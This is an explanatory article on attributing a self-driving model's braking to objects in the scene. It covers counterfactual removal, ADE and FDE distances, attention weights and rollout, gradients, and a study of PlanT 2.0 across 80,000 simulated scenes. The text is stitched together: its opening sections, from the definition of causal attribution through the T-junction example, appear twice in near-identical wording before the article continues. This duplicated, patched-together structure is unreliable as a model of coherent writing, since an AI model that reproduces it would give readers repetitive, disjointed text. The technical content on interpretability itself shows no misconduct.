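# Attributing a self-driving vehicle's actions to the regions and objects around it

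## What it means to say that an object made the car brake

In automated driving, causal attribution is the attempt to work out which parts of a traffic scene made a vehicle act as it did, and how much each part contributed. It is needed because of how engineers now build driving software. In the older, modular design, separate components find the objects, plan a way past them and operate the controls, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the component that caused it. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, contrast that design with end-to-end learning, in which one trained model maps sensor data straight to driving commands. Such a model contains millions or billions of numerical weights and no line of code such as "brake if there is a pedestrian", so when the vehicle slows down, someone has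 to run experiments to find out what in the scene the model was responding to.

A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 6 metres per second, about 22 km/h. Researchers call this car the ego vehicle, meaning the vehicle whose action needs explaining. A slow car is ahead of it, a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and the traffic light is red. The ego vehicle brakes. The slow car, the pedestrian and the red light are each a good reason to brake, and the braking looks the same whichever of them the model used. The model may also have used none of them and braked because of the stripes on the road or because the car was already slowing down.

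### What goes into a driving model and what comes out

A driving model is a learned system that turns sensor data, or a list of objects, into control commands or a plan. Its inputs determine what an action can be attributed to, and what counts as "braking" depends on its outputs.

The simplest models take a picture and return a control value. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of human driving and used it to train a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. When driving, the network took one image from a front camera and returned the inverse turning radius, which is zero for driving straight, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The human driver's steering was the only training signal, and the network was given no labels for road edges. It only steered, but other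 models of this type also return a speed or an acceleration, so the question of why the car braked applies to them. Researchers still build models that rely on cameras alone. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single machine with eight processors.

Other models take a list of objects as input instead of a picture. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner whose list has one entry per car, pedestrian, traffic light or stop sign. Each entry is a box with a position, a heading and a class. The planner also receives a coarse map of the road, the route and the speed limit. It outputs a planned trajectory for the ego vehicle, made up of eight future positions a quarter of a second apart, which set the speed, and twenty points a metre apart, which set the steering. When the planner brakes,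 the timed positions get closer together. The list comes from a simulator, so the planner never has to recognise a pedestrian in an image, which makes it convenient to study but rather unlike a car on a real street.

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. Several recent attribution studies use NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then plans 64 positions at ten per second, covering a little over six seconds. In the more detailed account in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a vision-language model writes a text that links the driving decision to its causes. A separate component, the action expert, then refines random noise into values for acceleration and curvature, using what the language model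 computed from the images and the text. Those values become the trajectory. NVIDIA has since enlarged the family from 10 billion to 32 billion parameters, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

The text and the trajectory are two separate outputs, so only an experiment can show whether they are closely related. This holds even when the text reads like an attribution, as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing" might in the running scene.

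### Taking something out and planning again

An attribution gives each region or object in the scene a score for how much it contributed to one action. A region is a patch of the image, which may contain half a car, a shadow or bare asphalt. An object is something a driver could name, such as the slow car. The slow car already has its own entry in an object list, but in an image somebody has to outline it before it can be scored.

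To find out whether the pedestrian contributed, one can remove the pedestrian and run the model again. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the input while the rest stays the same. It produces a counterfactual scene, here the same crossing with the same light and the same slow car but nobody at the kerb. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) explain in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that one can separate the effect of the changed part from chance associations between input and output only if the rest stays fixed.

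Write $s$ for the scene, $s_{-i}$ for the same scene without object $i$, and $\tau(\cdot)$ for the trajectory that the model plans. The effect of object $i$ is then

$$E_i = D\big(\tau(s),\, \tau(s_{-i})\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between two trajectories. For a model that returns a single number, $D$ is just the difference between two numbers.

Removing an object while keeping everything else as it was can understate the object's effect. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) remove objects from the camera images of driving VLAs and leave the ego vehicle's motion history and the text instructions unchanged. This is the correct procedure, but if the car has been slowing down for a pedestrian over the past second, the history still contains the slowing after the pedestrian is removed.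 The experiment therefore measures the effect of the pedestrian's appearance in the images, given that history, which can be smaller than the effect of the pedestrian having been there at all.

Asking a model about a counterfactual scene is also different from intervening. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving VLAs, includes one about a truck parked on the other side of the road. The question describes a case in which the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line, and the model must say whether it could have kept its steering unchanged and give three waypoints for that case. A good answer is evidence that the model can reason about trucks, but it doesn't show whether the real truck influenced the plan the model would have made without the question.

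For $D$, researchers mostly use two distances. If one plan has positions $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and the other $q_1,\dots,q_T$, then

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - q_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - q_T\rVert.$$

ADE, the average displacement error, is the mean distance between the two plans at matching moments. FDE, the final displacement error, is the distance at the last moment. The word "error" comes from forecasting, where the same formulas compare a prediction with what a driver did, and a large value means a poor prediction. In attribution, the same model produces both plans, and neither serves as the correct answer. Manalu and colleagues stress that a large value shows only that the plan changed, not that the new plan is better, worse or less safe.

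Suppose, with invented figures, that the model plans three waypoints, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. With the whole scene in place it brakes at 4 m/s² and comes to rest after 1.5 seconds, so the waypoints lie 2.5, 4.0 and 4.5 metres ahead. Now delete the red light. The slow car is still in front, so the model brakes, but only half as hard, and the waypoints lie at 2.75, 5.0 and 6.75 metres. The gaps between the plans are 0.25, 1.0 and 2.25 metres. They add up to 3.5, so the ADE is about 1.17 metres, and the FDE is 2.25 metres. The same sum for each object gives the attribution for the whole scene:

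| Object removed | Waypoints ahead (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, 4.0, 4.5 | – | – |
| Red light | 2.75, 5.0, 6.75 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| Slow car | 2.6, 4.4, 5.4 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian | 2.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The pedestrian may have scored zero because the light and the slow car were enough to stop the vehicle without one, a situation that researchers call overdetermination, so the zero does not show that the model ignores pedestrians. The scores are also unsigned, so an object whose removal made the car brake harder would get a positive score too. Finally, a metre of extra braking counts the same as a metre of swerving, a problem Lusvarghi and Gozalvez avoid by comparing the planned speed and the planned path separately.

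Some effects are too small to mean anything. When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez changed the order of the entries in PlanT 2.0's object list, the plan shifted slightly, although the scene was the same. They used the 99th percentile of those shifts, 2.0 m/s in speed and 1.5 metres in path, as the noise floor, which is how much the output varies when nothing relevant has changed. In the worked example, the red light makes a difference of 2 m/s at the one-second mark, so it would be borderline by that measure.

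Driving VLAs like Alpamayo add another kind of noise. The action expert starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same scene can differ. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) averages several sampled trajectories for each scene and compares the averages, while Manalu and colleagues compare pairs of runs that share a random seed.

Inputs other than objects can also be causes. Gerstenecker and colleagues took a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road and raised the speed limit in PlanT 2.0's input from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. The planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. A table that lists only objects would omit the speed limit's influence.

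These experiments need scenes that a researcher can edit, and they often use nuScenes or CARLA. nuScenes is a collection of recorded city driving from Boston and Singapore. Its images are real, but to remove a pedestrian, a researcher has to paint plausible background over the person (inpainting), which may itself affect the model. CARLA is a driving simulator, so a researcher can delete a car and leave everything else unchanged.

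### Four questions about one braking car

People who ask why the car braked may want to know what in the scene changed the model's output, what a human driver would have reacted to, what was dangerous, or who would be legally to blame if somebody got hurt. The answers often coincide, which is probably why people confuse the questions.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a case where the model's answer and the human answer differ. The ego vehicle, which runs the open-source driving software Autoware, approaches a T-junction at 50 km/h, intending to go straight on. When another car turns across its way, the plan differs from the plan for an empty road by an ADE of 6.1 metres. When the other car stops and yields, the two plans are identical and the ADE is zero. Yet a dataset labelled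 by human annotators marks the yielding car as relevant. I would not exactly call this an annotation mistake, because the annotators were judging what deserves attention, and a careful driver does watch a car waiting at a junction. The ADE measures only how much the other car changed the plan.

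## What it means to say that an object made the car brake

Causal attribution, in automated driving, means working out which parts of a traffic scene made a vehicle act as it did, and how much each part contributed. In the older, modular design, separate components detect objects, plan a path around them and operate the controls, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the component that made it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) contrasts that design with end-to-end learning, in which one trained model maps sensor data directly to driving commands. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights rather than explicit rules such as "brake if there is a pedestrian", so when the vehicle slows down, engineers have to find out by experiment what in the scene the model was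 responding to.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 6 metres per second, about 22 km/h. Researchers call this car the ego vehicle, meaning the vehicle whose action needs explaining. A slow car is moving ahead of it, a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and the traffic light is red. The ego vehicle brakes. The slow car, the pedestrian and the red light are each a good reason to brake, and the braking looks the same whichever of them the model used. The model may also have used none of them, and braked because of the stripes on the road or because the ego vehicle was already slowing down.

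### What goes into a driving model and what comes out

A driving model is a learned system that turns sensor data, or a list of objects, into control commands or a plan. Its inputs determine what its actions can be attributed to, and what counts as "braking" depends on its outputs.

The simplest models take a picture and return a control value. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of human driving and used it to train a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. On the road, the network took one image from a front camera and returned the inverse turning radius, a number that is zero for driving straight, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. Its only training signal was the human driver's steering, so it was never given labels for features such as road edges. The network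 did not control braking, but other models of this type also return a speed or an acceleration, so one can ask why they braked. Researchers still build models that rely on cameras alone. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single machine with eight processors.

Other models take no images as input. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner whose input is a list with one entry per car, pedestrian, traffic light or stop sign. Each entry is a box with a position, a heading and a class. The planner also receives a coarse map of the road, the route and the speed limit. It outputs a trajectory for the ego vehicle, made up of eight future positions a quarter of a second apart, which set the speed, and twenty points a metre apart, which set the steering. Braking appears in this plan as timed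 positions that get closer and closer together. The input list comes from a simulator, so the planner does not have to detect pedestrians in images. This makes it convenient to study but rather unlike a car on a real street.

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. Recent attribution work often uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the ego vehicle's own recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then plans 64 positions at ten per second, a little over six seconds of driving. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a vision-language model writes the text, which links the driving decision to its causes. A separate component, the action expert, then starts from random noise and uses what the language model computed from the images and text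 to refine it into acceleration and curvature values, which become the trajectory. NVIDIA has since enlarged the family from 10 billion to 32 billion parameters, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

The text and the trajectory are separate outputs of the model, so only an experiment can show whether they have much to do with each other. This is true even when the text looks like a ready-made attribution, as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing" might in the running scene.

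### Taking something out and planning again

An attribution scores how much each region or object in the scene contributed to one action. A region is a patch of the image that may contain half a car, a shadow or bare asphalt. An object is something a driver could name, such as a slow car. An object list already has an entry for the slow car, but in an image someone has to outline the car before it can be scored.

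One can test whether the pedestrian contributed to the braking by removing the pedestrian from the scene and running the model again. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the input while the rest stays the same. It produces a counterfactual scene, here the same crossing with the same light and the same slow car but nobody at the kerb. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) explain in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that one can separate the effect of the changed part from associations between input and output that involve no influence only if the rest stays fixed.

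Write $s$ for the scene, $s_{-i}$ for the same scene without object $i$, and $\tau(\cdot)$ for the trajectory that the model plans. The effect of object $i$ is then

$$E_i = D\big(\tau(s),\, \tau(s_{-i})\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between two trajectories. For a model that returns a single number, $D$ is just the difference between two numbers.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) removes objects from the camera images of driving VLAs and leaves the ego vehicle's motion history and the text instructions unchanged. This is the correct procedure, but if the car has been slowing down for a pedestrian over the past second, the history still contains that slowing after the pedestrian is removed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the pedestrian's appearance in the images,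 given that history, which can be smaller than the effect of the pedestrian having been there at all.

Asking a model about a counterfactual scene is also different from intervening. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving VLAs, includes one about a parked truck on the other side of the road. The model must answer whether it could have kept the same steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line, and give three waypoints for that case. A good answer is evidence that the model can reason about trucks, but it doesn't show whether the real truck influenced the model's plan for the actual scene.

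For $D$, researchers mostly use two distances. If one plan has positions $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and the other $q_1,\dots,q_T$, then

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - q_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - q_T\rVert.$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two plans at matching moments, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment. The word "error" comes from forecasting, where the same formulas compare a prediction with what a driver did and a large value means a poor prediction. In attribution, both trajectories come from the same model and neither is the right answer. Manalu and colleagues stress that a large value shows only that the plan changed, not that the new plan is better, worse or less safe.

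Suppose, with invented figures, that the model plans three waypoints, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. With the whole scene in place it brakes at 4 m/s² and comes to rest after 1.5 seconds, so the waypoints lie 2.5, 4.0 and 4.5 metres ahead. Now delete the red light. The slow car is still in front, so the model brakes, but only half as hard, and the waypoints lie at 2.75, 5.0 and 6.75 metres. The gaps between the plans are 0.25, 1.0 and 2.25 metres. They add up to 3.5, so the ADE is about 1.17 metres, and the FDE is 2.25 metres. The same sum for each object gives the attribution for the whole scene:

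| Object removed | Waypoints ahead (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, 4.0, 4.5 | – | – |
| Red light | 2.75, 5.0, 6.75 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| Slow car | 2.6, 4.4, 5.4 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian | 2.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The pedestrian's score of zero does not show that the model ignores pedestrians, since the light and the slow car may have been enough to stop the vehicle without one. Researchers call this overdetermination. The scores in the table are also unsigned, so an object whose removal made the car brake harder would get a positive score too. And a metre of extra braking counts the same as a metre of swerving. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez avoid that last problem by comparing the planned speed and the planned path separately.

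Some effects are too small to mean anything. When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez changed the order of the entries in PlanT 2.0's object list, the plan shifted even though the scene was the same. They used the 99th percentile of those shifts as the noise floor, which is the amount the output varies when nothing relevant has changed. It was 2.0 m/s in speed and 1.5 metres in path. In the worked example, the red light changes the speed by 2 m/s at the one-second mark, so it would be a borderline case by that measure.

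Models like Alpamayo add another kind of noise, because the action expert starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same scene can differ. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) average several sampled trajectories for each scene and compare the averages, while Manalu and colleagues pair runs that share a random seed.

Inputs other than objects, such as the speed limit, can also be causes. Gerstenecker and colleagues took a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road and raised the speed limit in PlanT 2.0's input from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. The planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. A table that lists only objects would omit this influence.

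These experiments need scenes that a researcher can edit, and they often use nuScenes or CARLA. nuScenes is a collection of real city driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. To remove a pedestrian from one of its images, someone has to paint plausible background over them (inpainting), and the painting may itself affect the model. CARLA is a driving simulator, so a researcher can delete a car and leave everything else unchanged.

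### Four questions about one braking car

Someone who asks why the car braked may want to know what in the scene changed the model's output, which is the question causal attribution addresses. They may also want to know what a human driver would have reacted to, what was dangerous, or who would be legally to blame if somebody got hurt. The answers often coincide, which is probably why people confuse the questions.

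Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a case where the model and human observers disagree about whether a car is relevant. Their ego vehicle, which runs the open-source driving software Autoware, approaches a T-junction at 50 km/h on a route that goes straight on. When another car turns across its path, the plan differs from the plan for an empty road by an ADE of 6.1 metres. When the other car stops and yields, the two plans are identical, so the ADE is zero. Human annotators of an earlier dataset had nevertheless labelled a car like that as relevant. They were hardly mistaken, since they were judging what deserves attention, and a careful driver watches a car waiting at a junction. The ADE measures only how much the car changed the plan.

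Objects that a human driver would not brake for can also affect a vehicle's plan. Panda and colleagues removed objects one by one from 210 nuScenes images and found cases in which a pedestrian who had already crossed affected Alpamayo's plan more than one stepping into the vehicle's path. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Their rankings change considerably from one random seed to the next, so any single case is weak evidence. The difference from human drivers doesn't show that the measurement is wrong, and if the racket did affect the plan, the engineers need to know.

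An object's effect on the car's driving is also different from the danger it poses. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez collect several safety-oriented definitions from earlier work, in which an object is relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision. By that standard, the pedestrian at the kerb may well be the most important object in the running scene, even though the pedestrian's ADE in the table is zero. A harmless shadow would get a high ADE if the model braked for it. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define relevance as an object's effect on the vehicle's driving, and they point out that anyone who needs a safety measure can narrow the definition.

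Attribution is even further from establishing legal blame. Lawyers use a counterfactual test, whether the harm would have happened but for some act, but they apply it to the conduct of people and companies, and then consider duties and fault. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes and the driver behind runs into it. Attributing the braking to the red light doesn't settle whether that driver kept a proper distance, or whether the manufacturer tested the software well enough. A court might still want to see the attribution as one piece of evidence about what the software did.

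### Where correlation gets in

Even for someone who sticks to the model's output, correlation can spoil the answer, either through the score or through the model.

A score can correlate with an object's influence on the car's actions without measuring that influence. The usual example is an attention weight, which governs how strongly information from one input gets mixed into the model's internal summary of another. The model already computes these weights, so they are easy to read, but a high weight on the slow car doesn't prove that the slow car caused the braking. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez warn that the weight describes how information travels through the model, not how it affects the output. They show an intersection where attention was high on the car directly ahead, which was leaving the junction and had no real effect on the plan, but did not highlight the car crossing the self-driving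 vehicle's path. They suggest this happened because PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the car in front. Since that car usually matters, a high weight on it is usually right, but the weight reflects this correlation rather than the car's effect in a particular case.

The model itself can also rely on a correlation. Suppose that in the training recordings the ego vehicle nearly always reached red lights behind another car that was stopping. A model could learn to brake for the car and never learn about the light. In the running example it would correctly brake, and its plan would stay the same if the light were removed, but without the slow car it would drive through the red light. A causal attribution would correctly identify the slow car as the cause of the braking, even though that is a terrible reason to brake at a red light. Researchers call this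 kind of reliance causal confusion.

In CARLA's construction sites, a warning sign stands in front of a group of cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0 no longer steered around the obstacle. It had learned to rely on the cones, which had been there every time. KE:SAI names a related fault, the copycat problem, as one of two key challenges in training driving models. The model learns to repeat its own recent motion, because a car that was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. In the running example, such a model could be braking because it was already braking. Removing objects one at a time would not reveal this, since the motion history stays fixed.

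An attribution that correctly identifies a bad reason is still a good attribution, and probably the most useful kind. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports an experiment with a flawed classifier that predicted from an image whether the car could turn right. Unknown to the participants, obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. None of the 20 people who saw no explanations found the flaw, while 65% of the 20 who saw counterfactual explanations did. These were edited images that showed what would have changed the answer. The groups were small and the model answered only one yes-or-no question, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Zablocki distinguishes interpretable explanations, which people can understand, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's processing. A method that always gave sensible reasons would be highly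 interpretable, but nobody using it would have found the flaw.

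## Reading attention weights and gradients

The attributions that take the least computation use numbers that a driving model already produces or can produce with little extra work. The model computes attention weights on every run. Gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, take one additional backward pass through the network. Neither method requires editing the scene, which saves work, but without removing anything it takes other experiments to find out whether they identify causes.

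### How attention works in an object-level planner

Attention is convenient to study in PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, because each vehicle enters the model as a single unit. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes a vehicle with six numbers: its speed, two coordinates, heading, length and width. It describes pieces of the route in a similar way. A learned matrix converts the six numbers into a much longer list of numbers, called a token. PlanT adds one token that corresponds to nothing on the road and collects the information used for the plan. A small decoder turns that token into four future positions. PlanT 2.0 has 28 such plan tokens, one for each of the eight timed positions and twenty path points it outputs.

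The tokens exchange information in layers. In each layer, the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for every token $i$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer then adds the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the contents of token $i$, after one more matrix multiplication. So there is one weight for every pair of tokens, and each layer repeats the calculation in several parallel "heads" with different learned matrices. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers of eight heads. With nine objects in view it has 40 tokens, counting the map, the route and the speed limit, which makes 64 × 40 × 40 = 102,400 weights for a single plan. Anyone who wants one score per object has to boil these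 down somehow.

A large attention weight on an object does not always mean that the object affected the plan. The weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero passes on almost nothing, and later layers can cancel what does get through. The weights a token assigns must also add up to one, so some object will have the highest weight even when no object affects the plan.

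Only tokens can have attention weights. In the original PlanT, the traffic light is a yes/no flag that enters after the attention layers, so the red light in the running scene would have no attention weight, even if it made the car brake hard. PlanT 2.0 fixes this by representing the light as a box on the stop line. But its input includes pedestrians only while they are moving, so the pedestrian standing at the kerb would be missing.

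### Three ways of combining the weights

The simplest method, called Last, averages the heads in the last layer and takes the weight from a plan token to each object. Another, called Sum, adds up the weights from all heads and layers.

Both have a problem with mixing. After the first layer, the slow car's token no longer describes just the slow car, because the layer has added information from other tokens to it. A weight on that token in a later layer may really be passing on something about the red light. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to deal with this. Each layer adds new information to what a token already contains, so they mix the head-averaged attention matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$ of layer $l$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part that stays put. Then they multiply the layers together:

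$$\hat A = \tilde A^{(L)}\cdots \tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I.$$

The entry of $\hat A$ for a plan token and an object sums over every route by which information could have travelled from the object to that token.

Here is an invented example with two layers, one head and three tokens. Each row shows where a token takes its information from.

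| Layer and token | From plan | From slow car | From red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, plan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, slow car | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, red light | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, plan | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last layer's weights give the slow car 0.5 and the red light 0.3. Summing the weights over both layers gives them 0.9 and 0.5. Rollout first averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, so the plan's row in layer 2 becomes 0.6 for the plan itself, 0.25 for the car and 0.15 for the light. Multiplying this row by the adjusted layer 1 weights gives the slow car 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the red light 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.31. The red light scores higher here because the car's token absorbed so much information about the light in layer 1. All three calculations use the same attention weights, so the apparent reason for braking depends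 on how one combines them.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the attention scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, where the scores' correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

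Rollout is still an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes propagation through the attention weights, not the exact development of the model's internal states, which also depends on the value vectors and the other operations in each layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same scores whichever of the model's possible answers is being explained. A high score for the slow car therefore doesn't show whether that car made the planner brake or accelerate.

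### Naming the object with the highest weight

Renz and colleagues use Sum and treat the vehicle with the highest total as the most relevant. In many of their examples, this is the vehicle a driver would pick. When PlanT merges into another lane, the highest score goes to a vehicle approaching from behind. In another scene, two nearby cars are pulling away quickly, and the highest score goes to a more distant vehicle that PlanT would hit if it didn't brake. They also show a failure, where a car close behind the ego vehicle scores higher than the vehicle that matters. Their numerical test shows a rule-based driver only the highest-scoring vehicle, to check whether that vehicle matters for avoiding collisions. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez object that this doesn't measure the vehicle's effect on PlanT's own output.

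With images, it is harder to say which object a weight belongs to. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) added attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving model that takes top-down drawings of the scene as input. They multiplied the features at each location by a learned weight. The resulting maps were vague and highlighted nearly everything that might matter, and the model's accuracy fell. Kim and Bansal then compressed the attended features into a small summary vector and gave the planner the road layout separately. The new maps highlighted a few vehicles, and accuracy rose slightly. A sparse map is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the highlighted vehicles changed the plan. Jinkyu Kim and John Canny had earlier filtered attention maps by checking which highlighted regions affected the output.

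Driving VLAs divide each image into patches, so one object usually covers several tokens. Alpamayo turns each camera image into 180 tokens, and Panda and colleagues find an object's tokens by laying its bounding box over the grid of patches. Adding up the weights over those patches tends to give a bus a higher total than a pedestrian simply because the bus covers more of them.

### What a gradient measures

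If $v$ is the planned speed and $x_i$ is one input number, such as the brightness of a pixel or the distance to the slow car, the gradient $\partial v/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the planned speed changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly. The software that trains neural networks can compute this gradient for every input in one backward pass. The absolute values, plotted over a camera image, form a gradient map. If the input is a list of objects, one can combine the gradients for an object's position, heading and other properties into a single score.

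The local slope can be a poor guide to the effect of removing an object, though, because removal is a large change. Suppose a planner stops the vehicle when the slow car is less than 10 metres away, and beyond that raises its planned speed linearly with distance until it reaches 6 m/s at 22 metres. When the slow car is 8 metres away, the slope is zero because moving the car by a centimetre makes no difference. The car would therefore look irrelevant on a gradient map, even though removing it would raise the planned speed from zero to 6 m/s. At 21 metres, the slope is at its steepest and the car would look important, but removing it would add only 0.5 m/s.

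Learned planners do have flat stretches and sudden jumps like this. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the ego vehicle in four scenes where oncoming traffic should have stopped it from passing an obstacle. PlanT 2.0's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at around 10 to 15 degrees of rotation. In another scene, a parked car pulled out in front of the ego vehicle. The planned speed fell as the ego vehicle got closer, as it should, but below 6 metres it jumped to 36 km/h, which a slope measured at 7 metres would not have revealed.

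Most evidence that gradients beat attention comes from language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) removed words one at a time from the input of text models and compared the effects with attention weights using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The value of $\tau$ between attention and removal was about 0.33 for sentences from film reviews and 0.05 for one class of newsgroup posts. Gradients agreed with removal better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace could also often replace the attention weights with very different ones that emphasized other words and get nearly the same prediction.

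These were recurrent models, which read a text word by word and mix information between words before applying attention. In simpler models without that mixing, attention agreed much better with gradients, usually with a $\tau$ between 0.6 and 0.8. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's diagnosis and suggests that attention weights are likely to be less reliable in a planner with eight layers of mixing.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text models and reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and that gradient-based rankings often do better. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts the reply by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, who argued that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in general and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one.

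### Attention compared with removal in 80,000 scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez brought this question to driving. They simulated more than 80,000 scenes in two CARLA towns, with PlanT 2.0 planning for the ego vehicle and a traffic simulator called SUMO moving everything else. In each scene they removed every object in turn, ran the planner again and recorded the change in planned speed, $\Delta v_o$, and the average displacement of the planned path, $\mathrm{ADE}_o$. They define the relevance of object $o$ as

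$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\; \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

and call the object relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. The two divisors are the noise floors they measured by reordering the object list. Taking the larger ratio means that an object can qualify through speed or through steering. A slow car on a single-lane road makes the planner brake, for example, while the same car on a wider road may make it change lanes at the same speed.

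For the attention scores, they computed Last, Sum and Rollout and added up each object's weights over the two plan tokens that set the speed and the twenty that set the path. To decide which scores count as high, they sorted the objects from highest to lowest score, divided each score by the next one down, and looked for the first ratio above a threshold $\beta$. They flagged every object above that drop as relevant. Suppose the scores are 0.30, 0.27, 0.10 and 0.09. The ratios are about 1.11, 2.7 and 1.11. With $\beta = 2.0$, the rule flags the top two objects. With $\beta = 1.1$, the first ratio already exceeds the threshold, so the rule flags only the top object. If no ratio exceeds $\beta$, it flags nothing.

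Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant. These are the figures for Sum:

| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
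| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use $\beta = 1.1$ and the precision figures use $\beta = 2.0$, the best setting for each, so no single setting achieves both. On straight single-lane roads, Sum almost never missed the relevant object, but when it flagged only one object, that object was irrelevant nearly three times out of four. At multi-lane intersections, a single flagged object was relevant about half the time. The table has no recall figure for two relevant objects on straight single-lane roads because no scene of that type had more than one relevant object.

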